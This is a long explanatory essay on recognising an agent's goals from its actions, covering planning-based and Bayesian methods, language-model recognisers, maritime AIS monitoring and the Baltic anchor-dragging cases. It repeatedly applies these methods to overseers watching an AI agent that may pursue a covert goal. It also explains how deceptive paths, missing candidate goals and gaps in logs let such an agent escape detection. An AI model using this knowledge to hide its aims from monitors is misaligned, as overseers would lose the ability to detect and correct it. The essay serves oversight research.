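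Few tasks are as simple as walking to a point. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, extended the idea to any task that an ordinary planning program can handle. For each candidate goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions in the right order, and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If $\Delta$ is the cost of the plan with the observations minus the cost of the plan without them, the likelihood is

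$$P(O\mid G)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

The record can have gaps, because the planner fills in whatever is missing. The observer has to solve two planning problems per goal.

Comparing against plans that avoid the observed actions can distinguish between goals when counting extra steps cannot. Ramírez and Geffner imagine an agent that can move only horizontally or vertically and whose first move is up. Three goals lie above it, one to the left, one straight ahead and one to the right. Moving up first adds no steps to the shortest route to any of them. But an agent heading for the left or right goal could equally well have started by moving sideways, while an agent taking the shortest route straight ahead had to move up. The goal straight ahead therefore gets the highest probability. In the example with A and B, the full formula gives A a probability of about 0.81 if there are other equally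 short routes to A, and 0.88 if the best other route is exactly 2 steps longer.

The method assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both the agent and the observer know the starting situation completely. It also simplifies the likelihood, which depends only on an optimal plan that contains the observed actions and an optimal plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good optimal plans and one of them contains the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of a half, although an agent picking among the four at random would take them only a quarter of the time.

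Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem. In one, which resembles the problem an overseer faces, a hacker may be trying to break into servers, vandalise them, steal information from them or do some combination of these. The hacker's actions range from scanning ports to downloading files. There were 15 candidate goals on average, and the plans were about 20 actions long. When the observer saw only a tenth of the actions, roughly two, the true goal always ranked first, though on average 1.8 goals tied for first place. When the observer saw half the actions, the true goal always ranked first with no ties.

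Those impressive results come from simulated hackers who took the route requiring the least effort, hid nothing, and had goals on the candidate list. The scores also depend on good estimates of the effort each goal requires. In a puzzle where the observer guesses which of 20 words an agent is spelling with blocks, an optimal planner always ranked the true word among the most probable. A fast planner that stopped at its first solution left the true word out of that group 27% of the time, even with the complete record of actions.

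### Detours and changes of mind

When an agent's log shows it leaving an efficient path, an observer has to choose between several explanations. Similarly, someone who walks down a street, stops and runs back may be erratic, may have changed their mind, or may have finished an errand. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) studied how people choose between such explanations.

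Their method, Bayesian inverse planning, models the agent as a planner in a Markov decision process and then reasons backwards from its actions. An agent with goal $G$ in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a\mid s,G)\propto e^{\beta Q_G(s,a)}$$

where $Q_G(s,a)$ is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal if it starts with that action. Multiplying these probabilities along the path gives the likelihood. The calculation needs these values for every state and action, and the observer must see the path without gaps, two demands that Ramírez and Geffner's method avoids.

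Sixteen people watched dots move through simple mazes and rated how likely each dot was to be heading for A, B or C. The experimenters told them that the dots were intelligent aliens. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with three inverse planning models and a crude rule that looks only at the latest move:

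| Model of the alien | Correlation with ratings during the path | Correlation with ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A fixed goal with possible subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Heading wherever it last moved | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The crude rule does nearly as well as the best model because most of the paths were easy to interpret. The two differ when the latest moves fit two goals but the earlier ones favour one. In some mazes, an alien heading for B could have taken a short cut through a gap in a wall. When the alien went round the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its recent moves fitted both. If it then turned towards B, they quickly switched to B. The model with changeable goals reproduced both judgements, while the model with one fixed goal still favoured A after the turn.

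This inference depends on knowing that the gap was there, and a log rarely shows the options an agent passed up. The correlations measure the model's agreement with people, not its accuracy. They show that inverse planning is a good description of how people judge simple movements, but not that people or the model would be right about a subject that is trying to hide its goal.

### Movement towards an unknown endpoint

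Bridging distributions adapt goal recognition to ships and aircraft, which move continuously and whose positions sensors measure with some error. *Bayesian Intent Prediction in Object Tracking Using Bridging Distributions* (Ahmad, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) starts from the observation that a path may wander but has to end at its destination. For each possible destination, it builds a "bridge", a random path whose end is fixed there.

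With the simplest model of motion, a pure random walk, the expected position a short time $h$ later is

$$X_t+\frac{h}{T-t}\,(d-X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the current position, $d$ is the destination and $T$ is the arrival time. With 100 minutes to go, the object should cover about a hundredth of the remaining distance in the next minute. With 10 minutes to go, it should cover a tenth. The pull towards the endpoint therefore gets stronger as the arrival time approaches, and a ship that ignores it becomes steadily less likely to be going there.

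For each destination, the observer runs a Kalman filter, a standard tracking calculation that predicts the next position and measures how well the new reading fits. Multiplying these fits together gives the likelihood of the track so far. Since the arrival time is also unknown, the observer repeats the calculation for several possible times and averages the results, weighted by how plausible each time is. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each destination.

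Ahmad and colleagues simulated ships that started around 20 km from shore and headed for one of six harbours, arriving 50 to 250 minutes later. In most of the ten tracks they plotted, the method identified the right harbour early. It succeeded late only on ships that made a sharp turn, usually soon after the turn. In a further test on 100 tracks, using more than nine possible arrival times didn't improve the results.

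These simulations can't tell a coastguard much about real ships. The researchers generated the tracks from the same kind of bridge that they used for the inference, with the same range of arrival times, and the true harbour was always one of the six. They did have real data for a different problem, which was to predict which of 21 icons a person in a car was about to touch. On 50 pointing gestures by four people, bridged models that took account of velocity identified the icon earliest. But a person reaching for a touchscreen has no reason to mislead it. (The section on drones covers radar trials of these methods.)

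### When the true goal is not on the list

A third place in the walking example, C, lies 2 steps beyond A on the same route, so it is 12 steps from the start and 8 from the agent's current position. If the agent continues to C, its whole trip will take 12 steps, no more than the direct route from the start.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from the start | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Steps left after 4 steps | 6 | 8 | 8 |
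| Extra cost | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability with only A and B listed | 0.88 | 0.12 | – |
| Probability with all three listed | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

Adding C to the list lowered the probability of A from 0.88 to 0.47, although the agent's actions were the same. If the agent was going to C, an observer who had listed only A and B would have been 88% sure of the wrong answer, with no sign in the data that a goal was missing. The calculation can't find a goal that isn't on the list. *Domain Independent Goal Recognition* notes that Ramírez and Geffner assume that someone supplies a small set of goals explicitly.

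Scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 can also hide a bad fit. Suppose that after 4 steps the agent is 12 steps from A and 14 from B, because it has walked away from both. Reaching A would now take 6 more steps in total than necessary, and reaching B would take 8 more. The difference is still 2, so A's probability is still 0.88. An auditor should therefore report how well the best goal fits, as well as how much better it fits than the others.

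One remedy is to add a catch-all goal. Suppose the observer lists "somewhere else" and gives it a likelihood of $e^{-3}$ (about 0.05) whatever the agent does:

| Position after 4 steps | A | B | Somewhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from A, 8 from B | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 12 from A, 14 from B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

This detects an agent that walks away from both goals, but not one that is heading to C on a path that so far fits A perfectly.

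Ahmad, Langdon and colleagues (2017), in *If and When a Driver or Passenger is Returning to Vehicle*, added a catch-all alternative to the bridging method. To estimate whether someone is returning to a parked car, they compare a bridge that ends at the car with free movement that has no fixed end. The observer doesn't need to know where else the person might be going, but the method can't be used to identify that other destination. The paper illustrates the method with two smartphone tracks, which are more an example than a test.

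An agent with a covert goal will often do its declared task as well, so an auditor would need to list combinations as candidate goals, such as fixing a bug and also copying passwords. Ramírez and Geffner's method can handle these combinations, since its planner can search for the most efficient plan that achieves both goals. But it is hard to know which combinations to list, because there are far more of them than single goals.

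Listing the right goal may still not be enough. Suppose the observer includes C but gives it a prior of 1 in 10,000, and divides the rest equally between A and B. After the first four steps, C's probability is about 1 in 5,700. The rise comes entirely from the evidence against B, because nothing in the record so far distinguishes C from A.

### Letting a language model propose the candidates

A language model can write the list of explanations. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a system that uses a language model to write many short Python programs, each of which would produce the behaviour seen so far. ROTE then weights the programs using Bayes' theorem. A program gets a likelihood of $1-\epsilon$ for each action it predicts correctly and a share of the small number $\epsilon$ for each one it gets wrong. The system predicts the next action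 by a weighted vote of the best programs.

In one example, a household robot picks up a toy. This action fits both a program for putting toys on chairs and a program for taking them to the bedroom. When the robot then puts the toy on a chair, the weight moves to the chair program.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents followed ten hand-written routines, such as patrolling or collecting coloured blocks, and in a simulator of household chores. It predicted actions better than the other automated methods, by up to 50%. In the grid world, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of human observers, whether it was predicting scripted agents or people. The programs also worked in a new layout without relearning, but less accurately. People were still much better at predicting some tasks, including moving all the pink blocks to a corner, where the agent works towards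 an outcome.

This helps with the missing-goal problem because nobody has to write the list by hand, but the language model still has to generate the right program. ROTE also predicts actions, not goals, as Jha and colleagues acknowledge. The program "pick up a toy, go to a chair, put it down" could be exactly right without explaining why the agent does this. It resembles the explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof in which an agent has no preferences and just follows its policy. Predicting actions is enough for a robot that has to avoid bumping into someone, but an auditor looking for a covert goal needs to know what the agent would do when the routine no longer serves its purpose.

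### Language models as recognisers

An overseer could also give a language model the list of goals and the log, and ask which goal fits best. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models and no training examples. The test problems came from four standard planning domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. The paper compared the models with a method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. That method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the observer has already seen.

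| Recogniser | True goal among its top choices, 10% of actions seen | Same, all actions seen | Average share of top choices that were right, 10% seen | Same, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 99% | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% | 28% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% | 3% | 24% |

GPT-OSS's 67% on sparse evidence looks better than it is, because the model named almost five goals per problem on average, while the landmark method named 1.3. GPT-4o's result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use a model as a monitor, because seeing ten times as much of the record barely changed how often it included the true goal among the goals it named.

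Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the weak models have the domain knowledge but fail to combine a growing series of observations. Their set-up may partly explain this failure. They prompted the models to give scores before explaining them and didn't mention that the record could have gaps, so some models treated a missing action as a broken rule. GPT-OSS also produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, against about 1,200 for GPT-5.4, which suggests it did much more reasoning before it answered. But Qwen produced the most text and often returned no answer. Stronger models are now available.

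GPT-4o's explanations were unreliable too. They often contradicted its scores, and in one case the explanation was that no goal included a certain block, when several did. GPT-4o also tended to favour the first goal on the list. An overseer using a language model this way should shuffle the list and repeat the question, and shouldn't treat the explanation as an account of how the model reached its answer.

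Models may rely partly on familiar names to recognise goals. Gusmão and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' ability to make plans collapsed when researchers disguised the names of objects and actions. Nobody had yet run that test on goal recognition, and they list it as an open question. Evidence from planning tasks suggests that the collapse isn't inevitable. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning tasks with ordinary names and none with disguised ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the domain from its structure alone. In the four domains it didn't recognise, it failed only seven of the tasks it had solved with ordinary names.

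*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) likewise found only a mild decline when models had to work out game positions several moves ahead. Replacing the names with unrelated dictionary words hurt performance the most, and replacing them with random strings hurt it the least. An overseer can therefore do a quick check of a model's verdict by replacing the file and tool names in the log with random strings and seeing whether the answer stays the same.

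### How late a path can reveal its goal

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent doesn't care what the observer thinks. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina ask how long a path can keep its destination uncertain if the observer sees every step and scores the candidate goals by path cost. They call a step truthful if the real goal is strictly more probable than every other candidate at that step, and deceptive otherwise. The last deceptive point is the point after which every remaining step is truthful.

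There is a limit to how close to the goal this point can be. Around any goal $g$ there is a radius within which $g$ is certain to be the most probable, whatever route the agent took. If distances are the same in both directions, a lower bound on this radius against a rival goal $g'$ follows from the triangle inequality:

$$r=\tfrac12\big(c(g,g')+c(s,g)-c(s,g')\big)$$

Here $c$ is the shortest distance between two points and $s$ is the start. If there are several rival goals, the smallest $r$ applies. An observer can therefore use a map alone to work out in advance how much warning to expect.

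In the walking example, suppose A and B are 12 steps apart. Against B, the radius around A is $\tfrac12(12+10-10)=6$, so A must look more likely than B once an agent going to A has fewer than 6 steps left. For C against A, the radius is $\tfrac12(2+12-10)=2$, so an agent going to C can look at least as likely to be going to A until it reaches A. It needs no detour to do this, because the shortest route to C goes through A.

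The guarantee also requires that the real goal is on the list, that all goals have equal priors, and that the observer sees the path end. A ship eventually docks, but an AI agent's log may stop, or omit the decisive action, before anything distinguishes the covert goal from the declared one. If C is a theft, learning about it two steps beforehand may not leave time to prevent it.

An overseer who controls an agent's environment can change it so that the agent's goal becomes clear sooner. Keren, Gal and Karpas proposed this in 2014 and called it goal recognition design. They measure an environment by its worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal path before its goal becomes clear. The designer then looks for changes that reduce this number, such as blocking certain moves, preferably without adding steps to the shortest route to any legitimate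 goal.

If the only path to C started in a different direction from the path to A, an efficient agent's first step would show which goal it was pursuing. For a coding agent, an operator might move the passwords from the project's folders to a store with its own login. Fixing a bug would then never bring the agent near them, and a request for that login would be evidence of another goal long before the agent had copied anything. The original version assumes that agents take optimal paths, so its guarantees are weaker for an agent willing to waste steps. The designer can also only separate goals that somebody has thought of.

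## Ships: judging intent from position reports

Coastguards have to decide which ships in their waters deserve a closer look, and most of their evidence comes from the ships themselves. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio transponder that international rules require on passenger ships and on most other ships above 300 gross tons. It broadcasts a moving ship's position, speed and course every 2 to 10 seconds. Every 6 minutes it also sends the ship's name, type, dimensions and identity numbers, which the captain has typed in by hand.

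Other ships and coastal stations pick up these messages directly. *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual range as 20 to 40 km, because the curve of the Earth blocks the signal beyond that. In the open sea, only satellites can receive a ship's messages, and their reception is poor. Each of the two AIS channels has 2,200 time slots a minute, and a satellite covers such a large area that messages from different ships collide. Four Norwegian satellites collected about 4 billion messages in 2020, from around 60,000 ships in a busy month, but ordinary tracks still had gaps of minutes or hours.

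The crew can also create a gap in the record by switching the transponder off. International guidelines allow this when broadcasting would put the ship in danger, for instance near pirates, but a captain may also do it to fish in a closed area or pass cargo to another ship. AIS messages are also self-reported, and nothing in them proves that they are true. Coastal radar provides an independent check only within about 20 km of the shore.

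### From a track to a flag

A monitoring system usually starts by learning normal traffic patterns. It groups past tracks into routes and records the typical speed and course along each stretch. When a new ship appears, the system predicts its next position from its recent reports and uses the error between the predicted and reported positions as a suspicion score. Other rules flag particular events, such as a long gap in the reports or two ships meeting at low speed far from port.

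| Flag | Suspicious explanation | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the usual route | Undeclared stop | Bad weather, new orders from the owner |
| Gap in reports | Hidden fishing or cargo transfer | Poor reception, broken transponder, fear of pirates |
| Loitering | Waiting for an illicit meeting | Waiting for a berth, engine repairs |
| Meeting at sea | Secret transfer of fish or oil | Refuelling, change of crew |
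| Entering a closed zone | Illegal fishing | Passing through |

An analyst then looks at the flagged ship's history and decides whether to ask for a satellite image, call the ship by radio or send a patrol. Bernabé and colleagues write that detection still depends mostly on this kind of manual work and on officers' intuition.

Cargo ships are the easiest to score because they try to hold a steady course and speed. One method, which Bernabé and colleagues credit to d'Afflisio and colleagues, uses this to examine what a ship did during a gap. It treats the ship's velocity $v$ as wandering around a cruising velocity $u$:

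$$dv = -\theta\,(v-u)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here $dW$ is random noise from wind, waves and steering, $\sigma$ sets the size of that noise, and $\theta$ sets how strongly the ship returns to its cruising velocity. When the ship reappears, the method tests whether its position is consistent with a constant $u$. Suppose a freighter doing 12 knots goes silent for five hours. It should have travelled about 60 nautical miles, but it reappears only 36 miles further along its usual route, again doing 12 knots. Normal sailing would cover that distance in three hours, so two hours are unaccounted for. The ship may have met another ship or stopped to fix a pump.

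This test only works once the ship has come back, which is too late for a patrol trying to catch an illegal transfer in progress. It also doesn't suit fishing boats, which turn and stop all the time as part of their work.

### Telling deliberate silence from lost signals

Bernabé and colleagues wanted to flag suspicious silences within minutes. They had no examples labelled as deliberate, so they trained a neural network to predict from a ship's last 25 messages whether a satellite would receive another within ten minutes, which they could check in the data. If the network predicts a message and none comes, the system flags the silence.

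The network correctly predicted whether a message would be received in 99.5% to 99.8% of cases. This figure does not measure how well it detects deliberate shutdown. In the main test, the ship had gone silent for more than ten minutes in half of the 4.5 million tracks. The network flagged 8,868 of these 2.25 million tracks, or about 0.4%, because it had expected a message.

Nobody knows how many of the 8,868 flags were right, but the network's opposite mistakes allow a very rough estimate. It wrongly predicted silence for about 1,800 tracks, or 0.04% of all cases, and those can only be model errors. If it erred equally often in the other direction, about a fifth of the flags would be mistakes. The rest would be silences that were unusual for the place and time, but not necessarily deliberate.

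Bernabé and colleagues did find one convincing group among the flags. During 2020, about 50 fishing vessels went silent 10 to 20 times each beside Argentina's exclusive economic zone, the waters within 200 nautical miles of the coast where Argentina controls fishing. Some silences lasted for days, and the ships then reappeared close to the edge of the zone. A separate report by Oceana, a conservation group, described the same behaviour. Chance is a poor explanation for repeated silences across so many ships, but a single flag would have been much weaker evidence.

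Another weakness of self-supervised training is that the network may learn to expect silence in areas where ships regularly switch off their transponders. The places where ships hide most often would then look normal.

In a much smaller study, *Machine Learning-Assisted Anomaly Detection in Maritime Navigation Using AIS Data*, Singh and Heymann (2020) trained a network to sort two-minute samples into normal reception, deliberate switching-off and "power outage", their term for natural signal loss. It was right about 99.9% of the time, which seems at first to solve the problem of intent. The data came from three days of traffic around the German port of Rostock, with 133 moving ships used for training and validation.

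The labels explain the high score. A sample missing at least 90% of the expected reports after the first one counted as a power outage if the ship was more than 40 nautical miles from the receiver, and as a shutdown otherwise. A ship whose transponder broke down within that distance would get the same label as one whose captain had switched it off. More than 264,000 of the shutdown and outage samples were synthetic, and 1,875 were real. Most of the network's few errors fell near the 40-mile line. It learned to reproduce a rule about missing messages and distance, so the result provides no evidence that it can recognise a captain's intention.

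### What fishing boats may be hiding

Rodríguez, Irigoien and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of suspicious behaviour through anomalies in the tracking data*, looked for places where fishing boats stop transmitting more often than chance would predict. In a year of AIS data from 2014, they found 770,000 silences of more than 24 hours outside port. They divided the sea into half-degree cells and randomly assigned each boat's silences to cells a thousand times, with the chance of each cell proportional to the number of positions the boat had reported from it.

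Suppose a boat sends 10% of its reports from one cell and goes silent 20 times in all. About two of those silences would fall in that cell by chance. Seven or more would fall there by chance about 0.2% of the time, which passes the study's 1% threshold. Six or more would do so about 1.1% of the time, which narrowly fails it.

By this standard, 169,000 silences, or 22%, fell in cells where the boat went silent more often than chance could explain. Many were along the borders of protected areas, such as one west of Scotland, or near the limits of countries' economic zones. Rodríguez and colleagues think these clearly point to illegal practices. Many others were by Chinese and Italian boats inside their own countries' zones, which illegal entry can't explain. The researchers propose that these crews were hiding good fishing grounds from competitors.

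The test doesn't fully support this conclusion. It assumes that innocent silences are distributed across areas in the same way as a boat's received positions, but satellites lose more messages where traffic is heavy. A crowded area will therefore have fewer received positions and more silences, and may look suspicious for that reason alone. Some of the main hot spots were in crowded waters, in the Mediterranean and off East Asia. Bad reception is a less likely explanation for silences that line up along the edge of a protected area, because legal boundaries don't affect radio signals.

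Welch and colleagues (2022), in *Hot Spots of Unseen Fishing Vessels*, dealt with reception more directly. They considered only AIS gaps of at least 12 hours, more than 50 nautical miles from shore and in places where satellites normally receive the signal well. This left more than 55,000 suspected cases of deliberate disabling between 2017 and 2019, hiding up to 6% of the fishing fleet's activity. They linked these cases to unauthorised fishing and secret transfers of catch, but also to hiding from competitors and pirates.

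So even if every one of those shutdowns was deliberate, an observer who took them all as signs of illegal fishing would misjudge some of the crews.

No one in these studies went to check the flagged ships, so the methods' precision is unknown for deliberate shutdown, let alone for crime. Published figures from coastguards' working systems are also hard to find, and Bernabé and colleagues list feedback from the coastguard as future work. They do show that the workload depends heavily on how long a silence must last to count as a case. A threshold of one minute gives about ten times as many cases as a threshold of one hour. After talking to experts, they chose ten minutes, although the satellites may take up to 96 minutes to deliver their data to the ground.

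### Testing on invented anomalies

Labelled hostile cases are scarce because somebody has to find out what the crew was doing, which usually means boarding the ship or obtaining records from it. This is expensive, and a ship that hid its purpose goes into the data as innocent. Public AIS collections consist mostly of completed, routine voyages.

Researchers can create known anomalies by altering real tracks. In *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies*, Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026) used equations to add three kinds of anomaly to the tracks of cargo ships and tankers off western Australia. A position spike moves a reported point sideways without changing the reported speed or course. A route deviation changes the speed and course for a while and then brings the ship back. A close approach adds an invented second ship that passes dangerously near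 the real one. A language model suggested the timing and severity of each anomaly, but the equations alone determined the new values and the labels.

They tested 16 detectors. These were the best results on short track segments, when 5% of the segments contained an anomaly:

| Anomaly | Share of points that were anomalous | Best AUROC | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position spike | 2.4% | 0.55 | 2.8% |
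| Route deviation | 2.4% | 0.94 | 28.8% |
| Close approach | 2.3% | 0.75 | 7.9% |

Average precision here is the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all possible thresholds. Despite a high AUROC of 0.94, average precision was only 29%, even though anomalies were far more common in the data than smuggling is likely to be in real traffic. For position spikes, the best detector was barely better than picking points at random.

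The results also count against treating rare behaviour as suspicious behaviour. When Hwang and colleagues picked out the statistically rarest 5% of points, they caught 23% of the route deviations but only 3.3% of the position spikes, fewer than a random 5% would have caught. Context helped much more. In a separate experiment with labelled training examples, giving a detector the relative motion of both ships instead of one track at a time raised its best F1 score for close approaches from 16 to 42. (F1 combines precision and the detection rate, with 100 as the maximum.)

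Synthetic tests are useful for finding what a detector misses. If it fails to detect a labelled spike deliberately added to the test data, it can't be trusted to detect a similar one at sea. A high score is weaker evidence of how it will perform there, because the simulated ships had no crews trying to avoid notice and the equations describe only their movement, with no hostile purpose behind it. A detector could find every route deviation in the benchmark and still be no better at distinguishing smugglers from captains avoiding a storm.

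### False positions and borrowed identities

Deception is most effective against systems that judge a ship only by comparing its reports with each other. Bernabé and colleagues warn that a ship imitating ordinary behaviour perfectly would be very hard for their network to detect. Methods based on coastal stations may completely miss a vessel that is already silent when it enters the area, because it creates no new gap in its reports.

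Each ship should have its own identity number, but Bernabé and colleagues cite estimates that 0.5% to 2% of the numbers are used by more than one ship. Software that joins all reports with the same number into one track will then show a ship jumping across the ocean. In their data, 1% of messages came a second or less after the previous one from the same supposed ship, which is faster than the system allows. They attribute most such noise to reused numbers. Anyone looking for a ship that uses another's identity to deceive has to distinguish it from these mix-ups.

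False position reports can come from somewhere other than the ship. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. H. I. Sutton reported for *USNI News* that live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. Anyone judging intent from the tracks alone would have blamed the crews for a provocation when they hadn't left the harbour. Webcams independent of AIS exposed the false tracks, which even extensive analysis of the tracks themselves might not have done.

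Coastal stations can also check a reported position independently, because they can record the strength of each signal. A faint signal from a ship that reports being nearby is worth checking. Bernabé and colleagues describe a model by Ford and colleagues that estimates how likely a ship's silence is from how often receivers pick up other vessels in the area. If a satellite receives every ship but one, poor reception is unlikely to explain the silence. The model needs time to produce a confident estimate, so it is better for investigating a silence afterwards than for responding to it.

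### Finding ships that don't report

Satellite radar is the broadest check. The satellite sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes. A metal hull shows up as a bright spot, day or night, even through cloud. An analyst compares the spots with the AIS positions for the same moment. A spot without a matching report is a ship that isn't broadcasting, and a report may be false if the ship is large enough to show up but no spot appears at its reported position.

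In *Satellite Mapping Reveals Extensive Industrial Activity at Sea*, Paolo and colleagues (2024) used satellite data to map ships in the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. They found that public tracking systems missed 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels, and 21% to 30% of the activity of transport and energy ships. A picture of "normal" fishing based on AIS alone would therefore have covered only about a quarter of the industrial fishing fleet.

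Most of those missing ships can't be assumed to be hiding. Not every country requires its fishing boats to carry AIS, and some track them through private systems. Radar shows a vessel's presence and often its approximate length, but not its name or what its crew intended. The satellite also takes images only when it passes overhead, so a ship may arrive and leave between two of them.

Other independent sensors are more unusual. Bernabé and colleagues cite researchers who matched boat lights in night-time satellite pictures with AIS and discovered a fleet fishing illegally in North Korean waters, with a catch worth an estimated $440 million. Another study located fishing boats by tracking albatrosses, which follow them for food. Night pictures fail when crews turn off their lights or clouds block the view, and tracking albatrosses works only where the birds live.

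In the North Korean case, much of the evidence of intent came from the ships' location, because fishing there was illegal. A ship's position is much weaker evidence of intent when the same movement could be an accident or an attack.

### The dragged anchors in the Gulf of Finland

On 25 December 2024 the tanker Eagle S, sailing from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and damaged five undersea cables. The ship was linked to Russia's shadow fleet, which The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* describes as up to 1,000 ageing, obscurely owned vessels that export sanctioned Russian goods under other countries' flags.

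*Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025) sets out the prosecutors' account of the cable damage. The ship's anchor damaged EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, at about 12:26 pm. Finnish authorities radioed the ship at 3:20 pm to ask about its anchors, and officers replied that both were up and secured. The ship sailed on and damaged four telecommunications cables between 6:04 and 6:44 pm. The crew raised the chain at about 6:50 pm on the authorities' orders. By then the anchor had been dragging for several hours, over roughly 90 km.

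Position reports were good evidence that this ship was over each cable when it failed. The ship had also slowed, as expected with an anchor of more than ten tonnes on the seabed. By the trial, nobody disputed that the anchor had fallen and damaged the cables.

The officers and prosecutors disagreed about why the ship kept going. The officers said that the chief engineer had blamed the loss of speed on mechanical problems, and that the weather might have contributed. Prosecutors said that the officers had neglected to investigate an obvious sign that something was pulling on the ship. Once the anchor was down, the track was about as probable under either account as it was under sabotage, so it did little to change the odds between the three. Prosecutors charged the crew with intentionally neglecting their duties, but even they did not allege that the crew had set out to cut the cables or had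 acted on anyone's orders.

To support that charge, investigators needed evidence beyond the ship's AIS broadcasts. They had the ship's voyage data recorder, transcripts of radio calls, WhatsApp messages, a study of the damage to the cables and inspections of the anchor gear. According to the prosecutors, the brake was worn out, and the crew had tried to hold down a loose latch with a fitting too weak to bear the anchor's weight. This evidence suggests that the anchor fell by accident and that the officers should have known it might.

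No court has yet decided whether they were guilty. Helsinki District Court dismissed the case in October 2025 because it could not apply Finnish criminal law (*District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S*, 2025). The Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned the dismissal in August 2026. The central issue in the appeal was Article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which only the ship's flag state or a crew member's own country may prosecute over a collision or other "incident of navigation" outside territorial waters.

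According to a summary of the ruling in the CMI Database, a collection of maritime-law judgments, the judges accepted that the unexpected fall of the anchor and the damage it caused could count as such an incident, but that dragging it for more than three hours after the radio call, as the prosecution alleged, could not. If the crew had stopped and checked when the authorities called, at least the last four cables would have survived. The judges sent the case back to the district court, and by late October the Supreme Court had received a request for leave to appeal, according to Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026).

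Before the call, the ship's track was consistent with a crew that hadn't noticed the anchor. That explanation became less likely after the officers were asked about the anchor, gave a false answer and carried on at the same speed. The overseers had this evidence only because they intervened, as the ship's movement hardly changed after the call. The evidence still doesn't settle the officers' intent, since one of them said in his defence that he had answered in good faith because nobody had lowered the anchor since departure.

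A year later, the cargo ship Fitburg left a similar track, and the case ended in convictions.

| | Eagle S | Fitburg |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 25 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Distance dragged | About 90 km | About 130 km |
| Damage | One power cable and four telecommunications cables | Two telecommunications cables |
| Anchor lock | Worn and partly broken, according to prosecutors | In working order, the court found |
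| After the first radio contact | Carried on for more than three hours | Carried on for about two hours |
| Outcome by November 2026 | No ruling on guilt | Captain and boatswain convicted |

Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports the Helsinki District Court's reasoning in the case of the ship Fitburg. The anchor had been up when the ship left St Petersburg, and its lock worked. Investigators found a drag mark on the seabed running back to the edge of Russian waters. The court concluded that the anchor had gone down after the ship left port but before it left Russian waters. It held that the captain and the boatswain, who was responsible for keeping the anchor up, must have known it was down. The prosecution did not claim, though, that the captain had ordered it lowered or that the boatswain had helped lower it.

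The court also found that the act was meant to do society as much harm as possible and that only chance limited the damage. It sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. Both had pleaded not guilty, and The Insider's *Finnish court sentences captain and boatswain of ship that damaged underwater cables* (2026) notes that they could still appeal.

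That finding of purpose goes well beyond the evidence Demokraatti describes. A working lock makes an accident unlikely, and two more hours of dragging after the authorities called makes ignorance unlikely. Neither fact shows who lowered the anchor or whether anyone outside the ship had asked for it. In August, before the verdict, officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas told The Record that their governments were increasingly confident that the cable breaks were accidental and not directed by the Kremlin. The court and the officials may both be right, because the court judged what two men on one ship knew and meant, while the officials judged whether a state was behind a whole series of incidents.

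## Aircraft: judging intent from radar and broadcast positions

Air traffic controllers know what almost every aircraft is supposed to be doing, an advantage that coastguards lack. An airline crew files a flight plan before departure, with a route, a cruising altitude and a destination. The crew then flies under clearances, which are a controller's permissions to follow a particular route, climb or turn. The plan and clearances together form a declared task, which an observer can compare with the aircraft's track from minute to minute.

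Controllers also have several sources of evidence, and the crew controls only some of them:

| Source | What the controller learns | What the crew could withhold or falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Primary radar | Distance and direction, from an echo off the airframe | Nothing |
| Secondary radar | Distance and direction, plus an identity code and altitude sent by the aircraft's transponder | The code and the altitude, or the whole reply |
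| ADS-B (automatic broadcasts) | Position, speed and identity | Everything |
| Voice radio | The crew's own explanation | Everything |

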